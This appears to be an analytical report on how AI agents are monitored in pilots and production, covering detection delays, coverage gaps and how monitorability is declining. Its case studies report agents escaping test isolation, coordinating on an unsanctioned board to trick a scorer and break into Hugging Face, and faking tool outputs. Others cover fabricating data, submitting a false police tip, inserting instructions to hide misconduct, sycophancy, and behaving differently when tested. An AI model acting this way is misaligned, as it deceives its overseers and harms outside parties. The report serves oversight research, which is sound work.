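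Pilots also attract unusual attention, and doctors who know that the state, the press and a medical board are watching probably check prescriptions more carefully than doctors will two years later. Utah's middle stage reduces this problem because the system sends prescriptions without approval and doctors still check every one afterwards. If more errors reach patients at this stage than during prior approval, the increase shows how many errors the doctors' approval had been preventing. A company can do the same by dropping approvals for the last week of a pilot while still reading every run, if it can reverse the agent's actions.

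A 12-month pilot can miss some kinds of harm. Renewals last 30, 60 or 90 days, so a patient on 90-day renewals will use Doctronic only about four times in that period. A drug that slowly damages the kidneys may cause no symptoms until the pilot is over. Laboratory agents that gather memories or go through many summaries have also changed in ways that a few short cases would not reveal. Extending the pilot helps only if the company tracks the same patients and records each change to the system, because otherwise the cause of a late problem would be unclear.

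Observers can learn little about how agents affect each other from a pilot with few agents. Suppose a patient asks both Doctronic and August AI, another company with a renewal pilot in Utah, for the same drug on the same afternoon. Doctronic's identity check stops a patient from opening two Doctronic accounts, but it does not cover August AI. The prescription database should reveal the duplicate, unless one of the renewals has not reached it yet. Such a case might never occur in a pilot with a few hundred patients, but it would occur regularly in a state with dozens of competing services. The companies could test it by using made-up patients and telling the pharmacies not to dispense anything.

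Finally, a model may behave differently when the situation looks like a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro told them apart with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. The study didn't measure whether models act differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic examined this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In about 13% of the runs in an automated audit, the model's output included a remark that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognising tests, misbehaviour increased in some cases, though it stayed fairly low.

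In a live pilot, an agent is less likely to detect that it is being tested, because most of the cases are real. The risk is greater in shadow mode, where the agent might detect that nobody replies to its messages, and in planted cases with invented names and tidy facts. A team can remove words such as "pilot" or "trial" from the agent's instructions, build planted cases from old real ones, and compare the agent's behaviour on planted and real cases of the same kind. If the agent checks the customer's identity in 100% of the planted refunds but 96% of the real ones, the tests are making it look safer than it is.

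## Logs of agents in wide use and reports from practitioners

Utah's pilots have a few hundred patients at each stage. Companies whose agents are in wide use have logs of millions of runs, which can reveal behaviour too rare to appear in a pilot of 6,000 refunds. But nobody checks the true result of most of those runs, and each company decides what to publish about its logs.

### OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents

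In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. A model judge, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, read whole runs, including the agent's written reasoning and tool calls. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports that the judge covered about 99.9% of internal coding traffic. Severe cases went to a person within 30 minutes.

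The system checked tens of millions of runs in five months, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 conversations set off alerts of moderate severity, many because staff were testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming, where an agent works towards a hidden goal.

"Tens of millions" means at least 20 million, so moderate alerts came at most about once in 20,000 runs. With no top-level alerts in 20 million runs, the rule of three gives an upper bound on their rate of one in 6.7 million. The rate of actual cases could be higher, because the judge may miss some. If it recognised only half of the most serious cases, the upper bound on their rate would be one in 3.3 million. The record gives no bound for kinds of misconduct that the judge cannot recognise at all.

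If there were 20 million runs, the 0.1% not covered amounts to 20,000. These came mostly from custom or local set-ups, which may differ from the rest. The 99.9% coverage figure also refers only to coding traffic. OpenAI's monitors were not active in the security tests where the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*.

OpenAI has since extended the system, which it describes in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the system now covers all internal traffic of Codex, the company's coding agent, as well as training runs and evaluations of the most capable models. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* explains that a model reviews each coding run at the end of every turn and whenever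 the agent summarises its earlier work. If the model flags something, a second agent reconstructs what happened, and for sensitive work the system also compares the log with network records. This should help because model judges are known to make more mistakes when given only the agent's own account.

Help Net Security also describes an outside analysis of such monitoring by researchers at the University of Oxford and the non-profit SaferAI. They applied safety methods from aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants to a typical AI developer, based on public information from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. As of June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reviewed coding runs only after a session had ended, so a warning could arrive after someone had merged the agent's code. At Anthropic, people read about thirty summaries a week.

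The analysis identifies several ways monitoring can get worse without anyone deciding to weaken it. After a change of model, the monitor keeps applying rules based on the old model's behaviour until somebody updates them. Reviewers come to judge what normal code looks like from code that agents wrote, so their baseline shifts along with the agents' output. Companies also tend to remove monitoring rules that have never flagged a real problem. But if a failure occurs once in 20,000 runs, even a perfect rule against it has a 74% chance of flagging nothing in 6,000 runs, so a lack of flags is a poor reason to delete a rule.

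### What agreement with employees proves

OpenAI's monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, as well as cases that nobody had reported. This is good evidence that the monitor catches the kind of failure that people notice, but the strength of the evidence depends on the number of reports. As with the hard stops in Nolla's pilot, catching ten out of ten cases would prove little.

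The result is much weaker evidence about failures that employees do not notice. Suppose the agents have 100 failures that matter, of which 60 are obvious, such as a deleted file, and 40 are subtle, such as a test that no longer checks anything.

| Failures | Total | Reported by employees | Flagged by the monitor | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 60 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| Subtle | 40 | 0 | 4 | 36 |
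| All | 100 | 30 | 64 | 36 |

The monitor flagged all 30 reported failures and 34 others, but missed 36. Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. They multiply the two catches and divide by the number of animals caught both times. Treating the monitor's flags and the reports as the two catches gives 64 × 30 / 30 = 64 failures, which wrongly implies that the monitor missed none. The method assumes that the two searches are independent, which they aren't if both find mainly the obvious cases.

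People can look for subtle failures by reading a random sample of the runs that the monitor passed. But if they read 3,000 runs and found no failures, there could still be 20,000 missed failures among 20 million runs. OpenAI's newer system forwards a random 5% of the activity that its first layer of checks lets through. Internal coding runs skip that layer, so they aren't in the sample, and reading it won't show which failures the judge of coding runs misses.

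When failures are rare, a team learns more by planting known ones and counting how many the monitor catches. OpenAI now tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. It also uses several monitors, including older models, to check the same run, because a monitor built on the same model as the agent may overlook the same errors the agent does. The refund shop could test its monitor on 100 old cases in which staff had found an error, including some found only because a customer complained.

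OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* that its monitors may miss misbehaviour, that rare failures may take a long time to appear, and that its researchers' work may not resemble other people's. It adds that safeguards that block an action also hide what the agent would have done without them. If the payment tool rejects everything above $100, the shop will never see a wrong payment of $500, but it can count the attempts.

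### Comparing models on recorded work

When a company replaces a model, its users and their tasks are changing too, so a difference in the logs may have little to do with the model. OpenAI therefore also has different models continue the same recorded conversations, with identifying details removed. For agents, a separate language model simulates the tools from a snapshot of the files and the recorded replies. This lets OpenAI compare models on the same realistic work, and the new model can take different steps from the old one without affecting real systems.

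Imitated tools can be inconsistent, and a capable model may notice. It may then behave better or worse than it does in real use. People usually worry that it will behave better, but OpenAI found that models that often engage in "metagaming" respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Metagaming means taking into account what a test seems to be looking for. Models with better test results still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models.

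### How people change the way they supervise

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that more experienced users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, more often let it work without asking for approval. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions.

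This makes supervision an adaptation path. Suppose the refund agent gets four of its 200 daily refunds wrong, and staff catch 75% of the errors in the cases they check. If they check 80% of cases, they correct 4 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 2.4 errors a day, and 1.6 reach customers. If they check 60%, they correct 1.8 errors a day, and 2.2 reach customers. Customers then receive 38% more wrong refunds, but the agent appears to have improved because the number of daily corrections has fallen.

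Part of the change in Anthropic's data may not reflect growing trust, since Anthropic notes that some users may just be adjusting the default settings to their taste. The people with 750 sessions are also unusually heavy users. The data cover accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the study's publication in February averaged about five a day. These people may have preferred auto-approval from the start. A company running a pilot can separate these explanations by following the same employees from the first day to the last.

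The longest turns also grew between October 2025 and January 2026. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds, so a team that watched only typical turns would have missed the change. The growth was smooth across new model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Since mid-January the longest turns have become somewhat shorter. Anthropic suspects this is partly because the number of users doubled by mid-February and partly because people returned from holiday projects to more limited tasks at work.

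### Why interruptions are hard to interpret

Users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, from about 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as evidence that experienced users still pay attention, but intervene when something goes wrong instead of approving each step. That is plausible, but the switch to auto-approval could produce the same increase without any change in attention, because a user who approves each step can reject a bad one and rarely needs to interrupt. For example, if people interrupted 1% of turns when they approved each step and 21% when they didn't, a rise in auto-approval from 20% to 40% of turns would raise the overall rate from 5% (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21%) to 9% (0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21%).

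Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more help. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason, and many were not complaints. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, the user already had enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step personally (7%) or had changed the requirements (5%).

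The average number of interventions per session moved in the opposite direction among Anthropic's own staff, falling from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December. The success rate on the hardest tasks doubled over the same period, which is evidence that the agent's work improved, although Claude judged the success. Without such evidence, a fall in interventions is as ambiguous as a fall in corrections. The refund shop should therefore record why staff intervene, calculate the intervention rate separately for cases with and without prior approval, and have someone read a random sample of the runs in which nobody intervened.

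How often the agent asks questions is another possible indicator. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. A drop in the refund agent's questions about complicated claims might mean that it has learned the answers or that it has started to guess. Anthropic warns that an agent may also ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

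Anthropic could examine only single tool calls from agents that other companies build on its models, because it has no reliable way to link these calls into runs. Of 998,481 calls, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, which is probably an overestimate because Claude sometimes identified a person where there was none. Involvement was lower for complex tasks (67% of calls) than for minimal ones (87%). Only 0.8% of calls appeared to be irreversible, but an agent makes many calls in a run. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, a run with 40 calls would have a 27% chance of including at least one. They probably cluster in certain kinds of work, but Anthropic cannot check this from single calls.

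A later study by Anthropic covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026 from about 235,000 people, an average of 1.7 each. The sample is good for describing how people use an agent, but it contains too few sessions from most people to show how each of them changes.

### Monitorability

Logs are useful only to the extent that they show what an agent is doing. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this monitorability, and defines it as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it works as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) defines it more narrowly, as the extent to which an agent can be caught doing something undesirable. The narrower definition is easier to measure, for example as the share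 of planted failures that a monitor catches at an agreed rate of false alarms.

One agent can be easy to monitor in some respects and hard in others. The refund agent's identity check leaves a tool call and a reply in the log. Its reasons for believing a customer appear only in its written reasoning, if at all, and the log has no record of whether the customer broke the kettle.

*Monitoring Monitorability* found that, in practical settings, monitors that read an agent's reasoning did better than those that saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. But a new model may write out less of its reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). OpenAI says this was unintentional. The Stack reports that Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness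 at OpenAI, called the change an important decrease in monitorability, especially in tests where the model is under pressure to evade its monitor.

AISI reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening in its pre-release tests. Taylor and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected. OpenAI's results from March came from monitoring earlier models, so they may not hold for newer ones.

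If alarms fall in a pilot after a model update, the new model may be failing less often, or its logs may reveal less. The shop can find out which by testing its monitor on known failures of the new model before it trusts the lower number. It can also rely more on evidence that doesn't depend on what the agent writes, such as payment records and replies from the identity tool.

### What practitioners report

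The US standards agency NIST asked people who run and monitor AI systems what they find difficult. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, draw on three workshops held in April and May 2025 and on 87 papers. The participants included about 200 outside experts from companies and universities and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, which produced six categories of monitoring:

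| Category | What it covers | Example from the refund pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of correct refunds |
| Operations | Whether the service runs consistently | Failed calls to the payment tool |
| Human factors | Whether people understand the system and find it good | Customers who cannot follow a refusal |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | Fake claims written to mislead the agent |
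| Compliance | Laws and internal rules | Identity checks, the $100 limit |
| Large-scale impacts | Effects on people more broadly | Honest customers who stop making claims |

The gaps that practitioners described match many of the problems in the experiments. According to the summary in *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (Gauci, 2026), practitioners lack reliable correct answers for live cases and have no standard method for detecting drift in systems whose answers vary from one attempt to the next. Together, these gaps make it hard to set a sound baseline. User feedback doesn't fill the gap because it is often biased or too sparse. In the refund pilot, for example, customers will complain about refunds that are too small but probably not about ones that are too large.

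Logging is difficult because an agent's work passes through systems that belong to different companies. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities and fetch their credit histories. Even a bank willing to pay for complete logs would not have them, because other firms hold part of the data. The refund shop can reduce this problem by agreeing with its suppliers before the pilot on a shared case number and on who keeps which records.

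A 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, cited by Anthropic, found that agents in production tend to be simple and supervised by people. This fits the high share of human involvement in Anthropic's own data. The survey's finding may already be out of date, because Srikumar and Nguyen report that tools which take actions, such as editing files or making payments, rose between November 2024 and February 2026 from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use.

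Self-reports are good evidence of what organisations do and what gives them trouble. When people from competing companies and government agencies describe the same gap, the gap is probably real. The NIST workshops cannot show how common the gap is, because the participants were not a random sample and probably cared more about monitoring than most people. A survey of agents in production can also easily miss organisations that abandoned their agents, though these organisations may know the most about failure.

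Self-report is poor evidence of missed failures, because people cannot report what they never noticed. Suppose two companies each have ten serious failures in a month, and one finds nine while the other finds two. If a survey asks how many failures they had, the company with the worse monitoring will appear to have the safer agent. Answers about supervision can also mislead, since staff who approve proposals without reading them can still truthfully report that they approve every refund. In a pilot, the shop can compare such answers with its logs of how long each proposal stayed open.

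## Case reports of failures that monitoring missed or caught late

Surveys leave out failures that nobody noticed, but some of these are discovered later. If the company publishes the dates, outsiders can work out the detection delay and see what the company was monitoring at the time. OpenAI and Anthropic have published several such accounts since 2025. Most concern chat products or internal tests rather than controlled pilots, but the causes of the delays could arise in any pilot.

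### An update that users liked

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. Researchers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran prepared tests and safety tests, had experienced staff try the model, and gave it to a small number of users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the prepared tests generally looked good and the trial users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off but did not name sycophancy as the problem, and no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the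 good results with users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it relied on measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also partly used to train the update. A model that has learned to earn a thumbs-up will probably earn more of them in a trial, whether or not its answers are better. Likewise, a refund agent that has learned to get good ratings by granting refunds would earn better ratings as the shop's losses grew. A team that trains on a rating therefore needs a different indicator to check the result. For sycophancy, it could measure how often the model agrees with users who are plainly wrong.

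OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including the new use of ratings, had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the sycophancy together. If so, the sycophancy was emergent behaviour. OpenAI had also tested the combined update, but testing the whole system was not enough without a measure of sycophancy.

OpenAI staff watched early usage and feedback after the release and concluded within three days, by Sunday, April 27, that the model's behaviour was wrong. They changed its standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account to a good postmortem, the analysis that engineers write after an outage. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking a release when testers object, even if the measured results look good.

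### A fault hidden in the average

A few months later, three faults in the software that runs Claude made its answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that from August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer contexts. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour two days later. The other two faults began in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes excluded the most probable next word.

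Anthropic's benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and trial releases to small groups did not detect the decline. Users began to complain in early August, but at first Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from the normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, three to four weeks after the first fault began, and deployed a fix for that fault on September 4, by which time it had lasted 30 days. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic admitted the problems went unnoticed internally for too long.

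As with the kettle claims, a fault in a small share of cases hardly moves the average. Suppose a healthy model passes 70% of test questions and a misdirected request passes only 40%. With 0.8% of requests affected, the average falls by 0.24 percentage points. The pass rate on a 1,000-question test has a standard error of 1.4 points, and a team would need about 146,000 questions for a 0.24-point drop to be twice the standard error. With 16% of requests affected, the average falls by 4.8 points, and about 365 questions are enough. If the team grouped the results by type of server, a few dozen questions would be enough to detect the full 30-point drop among misdirected requests.

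The share of misrouted requests also understated how many people had a problem. About 30% of Claude Code users during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Some were affected much more than others, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. The refund shop should therefore count affected customers as well as faulty steps.

Anthropic gives other reasons for the delay. Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so test scores changed little. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Symptoms differed between platforms, so reports contradicted each other. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's change in traffic. A chart of complaints with every software change marked on it might have suggested the link.

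These faults arose without any change to the model or its instructions, so an unchanged copy of an agent on the same servers would have had them too. To detect them, the shop would have needed results from before the fault, or results for the same cases on another supplier's platform. A few lines of code that look for unexpected alphabets would have caught the stray characters, and Anthropic has added such tests. It also decided to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its customers.

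### Warnings that did not stop the work

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around these restrictions. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt (2026), reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their most common motive was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it.

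OpenAI's monitors were not running on these tests, but staff received several warnings. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in training left a note asking other agents for a missing file | None known |
| About May 26 | A team saw an agent use the message board and saw agents reach the internet against the rules | The leaders of the July 5 response were unaware of the board and its significance |
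| June 27 | A security alert led staff to a test whose agents were using the board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 5 | An alert followed an outage that the agents had caused | Staff took the affected service offline, blocked known weaknesses and resumed the tests on July 7 |
| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board | None known |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face | None known |
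| July 19 | An alert flagged unusual account activity | Staff began to stop the tests and linked their agents to the attack the next day |

The alert that led to a full response came 68 days after the first note. Somebody at OpenAI saw the behaviour after about 14 days, so roughly four-fifths of the delay came after that. A more sensitive detector could have shortened only the time before somebody saw it. To shorten the rest, OpenAI needed rules about whom to tell and who could stop a test.

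In early July, the responders dealt with a damaged service and a security hole. Rebuilding the service also erased the message board, but the agents still tended to look for one another and soon built a new board. The model that later drove the attack had trained while agents could use the first board. OpenAI went back through the logs of one training run and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication was fairly constant, but the rate of serious cases, such as agents sharing data, rose sharply. A monitor that counted all such messages equally would have missed this drift.

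Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It announced the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. The alert on July 19 concerned activity inside OpenAI's systems. On July 20, staff linked that activity to the break-in when they found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced.

A fixed limit would have suited this case, because agents that are supposed to be isolated should read no messages from one another. OpenAI could also have focused its inspections on the runs of agents stuck on apparently impossible tasks, which were the best place to look for trouble. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198.

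The logs were not fully reliable. Greenblatt reports that in more than 7% of about 1,300 transcripts, agents deliberately made a tool appear to return something it had not. The examples the investigators saw were obvious trial attempts, and agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

OpenAI now expects responders to a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it, which would not be enough under the new rule. The refund shop could apply the same rule to payments, since an hour's pause would do little harm when staff can process claims by hand.

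### Logs that nobody was reading

On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its own security tests. It found runs in which Claude may have reached the internet, and it stopped all such tests the same day. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that some models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

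Anthropic dates the earliest incidents to April, so the evidence had been in its logs for about three months. The company ran these tests without its usual monitoring for misuse. The models also had wrong information, because Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, according to Anthropic's explanation quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

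The useful indicator here was any connection to an outside address. The team could also have tried to reach the internet from the test environment before the first run. That would have exposed the mistake without having to interpret an agent's behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a later safeguard that checks for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test. When it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

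Anthropic found another failure even later. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a form saying that it had seen someone who matched the description. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic discovered this on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7.

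Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. A monitor that counted violations of the written rules might therefore have recorded none. Anthropic could instead have counted every action that changed something on an outside website, whether or not a rule covered it. In the refund pilot, this would include emails, address changes and notes on customer accounts as well as payments.

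The police website marked the tip as spam, so investigators never received it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). This prevented harm, but the people most likely to complain about a false tip never saw it, so a lack of complaints was no evidence that the agent was behaving well. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) mentions another case in Anthropic's October report, in which Claude submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Anthropic said that most of the behaviour in the report involved Claude working around a restriction, instead of stopping, when it could not complete a task as given.

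OpenAI took less time to detect the incidents it disclosed on September 16. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* (2026) reports that on July 18 an unreleased model added unrelated instructions to summaries of its own work, including one to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI discovered this in 27 summaries on August 9, 22 days later. In May, another model looking for revenue figures used an access key it had found online. When it still could not get the figures, it made them up and named the requested website as their source. OpenAI discovered this after ten days.

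During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.15% of the summaries that OpenAI monitored contained instructions to hide mistakes or misconduct, compared with 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra. A team that checks summaries only for missing rules would not find these added instructions, so it should also look for instructions that no person gave.

Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists the discovery dates of the six cases, and at least three were discovered on May 25. This suggests that OpenAI found several cases in one review. If so, the delay in detecting them depended mainly on when somebody decided to look.

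A search of old logs can have the same blind spots as live monitoring, because companies have too many logs for people to read and must let software do most of the reading. OpenAI examined millions of runs after the July attack, and Anthropic's later search covered 481 million transcripts. At one minute each, a person would need about eight million hours to read those transcripts.

### Comparing the reasons for delay

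| Failure | Who noticed first | Detection delay | Indicator that would have shown it | Main reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o update | Some testers felt uneasy; OpenAI recognised the problem after release | 3 days from the start of the release | Agreement with users who are wrong | No indicator for this behaviour |
| Misdirected Claude requests | Users | 3–4 weeks to an investigation, 30 days to a fix | Test results for each type of server | The average hid the fault |
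| OpenAI agents' message board and attack | An OpenAI team in May; Hugging Face in July | 68 days from the first note to the decisive alert | Any message between isolated runs | Staff saw warnings but did not stop the tests |
| Claude's access to real systems | Anthropic, in a review of logs | About 3 months | Any outside connection | Nobody was reading these logs |
| False tip to the police | Anthropic | 72 days, plus 9 to tell the police | Any form submitted to an outside site | No rule or check covered forms |
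| Unrelated instructions in summaries | OpenAI | 22 days | Instructions that no person gave | No check found them sooner |

The last column is a simplification because several cases had more than one cause. OpenAI lacked a measure of sycophancy, but it also overruled testers who had noticed something wrong. In July it had alerts, but it had also left its best monitors off. The column still helps a pilot team decide what to spend money on. Another indicator would have helped with GPT-4o, but Anthropic could have found the misdirected requests by grouping its test results differently. In late June, OpenAI already had enough information to stop the test.

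A team can check the last of these before a pilot begins. The refund shop could plant an obviously wrong payment in a copy of its system and measure the time until an alarm goes off, until someone reads it, and until someone with authority stops the agent. If the alarm takes two minutes and the decision to stop the agent takes two days, faster detection will not help much.

### Failures that never reach the public

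Published cases are not a random sample. OpenAI warned that its six September reports do not indicate how often such behaviour occurs, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. Companies may also withhold some of the cases they find.

In September 2026, outside researchers described about 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had left on an old German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode. The researchers could reconstruct the deleted pages because the wiki kept its edit history. Similar behaviour inside a company's own network would leave nothing for outsiders to find. Gizmodo reports that two anonymous sources told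 Reuters OpenAI had known about the posts for weeks. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

The law fills little of this gap. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover such events. A European code requires companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days and other serious harm within 15. But The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the reports go to the authorities, not the public, and that harmless misbehaviour may fit none of the categories. The deadlines also start only when the company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that does not look for incidents has nothing to report. OpenAI's new voluntary policy goes further in one respect, because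 it can cover incidents that harmed no one, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026).

The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. That would reduce the companies' control over which cases become public, though it would not reveal failures that the logs did not record.

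The published cases also don't give a reliable failure rate. Anthropic's first review covered more than 141,000 runs and found three incidents, or about one in 47,000. Its later search found four in 481 million transcripts, or about one in 120 million. The first rate is more than 2,000 times the second, mainly because the later search included so many other transcripts. All four incidents occurred in tests from the same outside partner, so the most useful denominator would be the number of runs in that partner's environment.

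Published detection delays probably understate how long detection takes, because failures that take longest to find are still missing from the record. Suppose a company has two failures a day, one that it finds after 10 days and one that it finds after 100. After 120 days, it has found 110 of the first kind and 20 of the second. The average delay among these 130 cases is 24 days, but the average for all failures is 55. The bias would be worse in a 30-day pilot, since no failure that takes longer than 30 days to find could appear in its results.

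### Judging warnings after the outcome is known

Early warning signs look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time, as with the testers' unease about GPT-4o. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers feel uneasy about 90% of bad updates and 30% of good ones. Then only a quarter of the updates that make them uneasy are bad, because 0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 25%. If OpenAI blocked every such update, it would block three good updates for each bad one. That could still be a sensible policy when a bad update reaches hundreds of millions of people, but judging it requires knowing how often testers were uneasy about updates that turned out well.

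The June 27 alert was also ambiguous. The agents were taking a test of their ability to attack software, so suspicious network activity was less surprising than it would have been elsewhere. The lack of a response to what the team saw in late May is harder to excuse. Agents had reached the internet although the rules prohibited it, and the team could have recognised this as a failure of the restrictions without knowing about the later attack.

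The length of a delay also depends on the starting date. OpenAI raised the decisive alert 90 days after agents wrote the first known file to the shared service on April 20, and eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face on July 11. The April date is useful for understanding how the behaviour developed, but a single unexplained file would have given staff little reason to predict an attack.

OpenAI has replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, and more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. This shows that the logs contained enough information for an early warning. But OpenAI had improved its monitors after studying this incident, so the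 result is weak evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar one. Replaying one attack also doesn't show how often the system raises false alarms.

A case from September is better evidence because it was a new event and the response came while the model was still in training. The model reached the live internet through a configuration error. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. However, this is only one success, and incidents that the system missed would not be listed alongside it.

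A pilot team can collect fairer evidence by recording its judgments before it knows the outcome. Whenever the refund shop's staff dismiss an alarm, they could note what they saw, why they let the agent continue and how likely they thought a real failure was. At the end of the pilot, someone could investigate a random sample of these alarms and count how many were real, including those that never led to a complaint.

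## Weighing the cost of monitoring against the cost of missed failures

Most of the companies in the published cases could have found their failures sooner by reading more logs, adding indicators or stopping work at the first warning. All of these cost money, but so does each day that a failure continues. A pilot team can compare the two by adding up

total cost = logging + automated scoring + human review + false alarms + (harm per failure × failures before detection)

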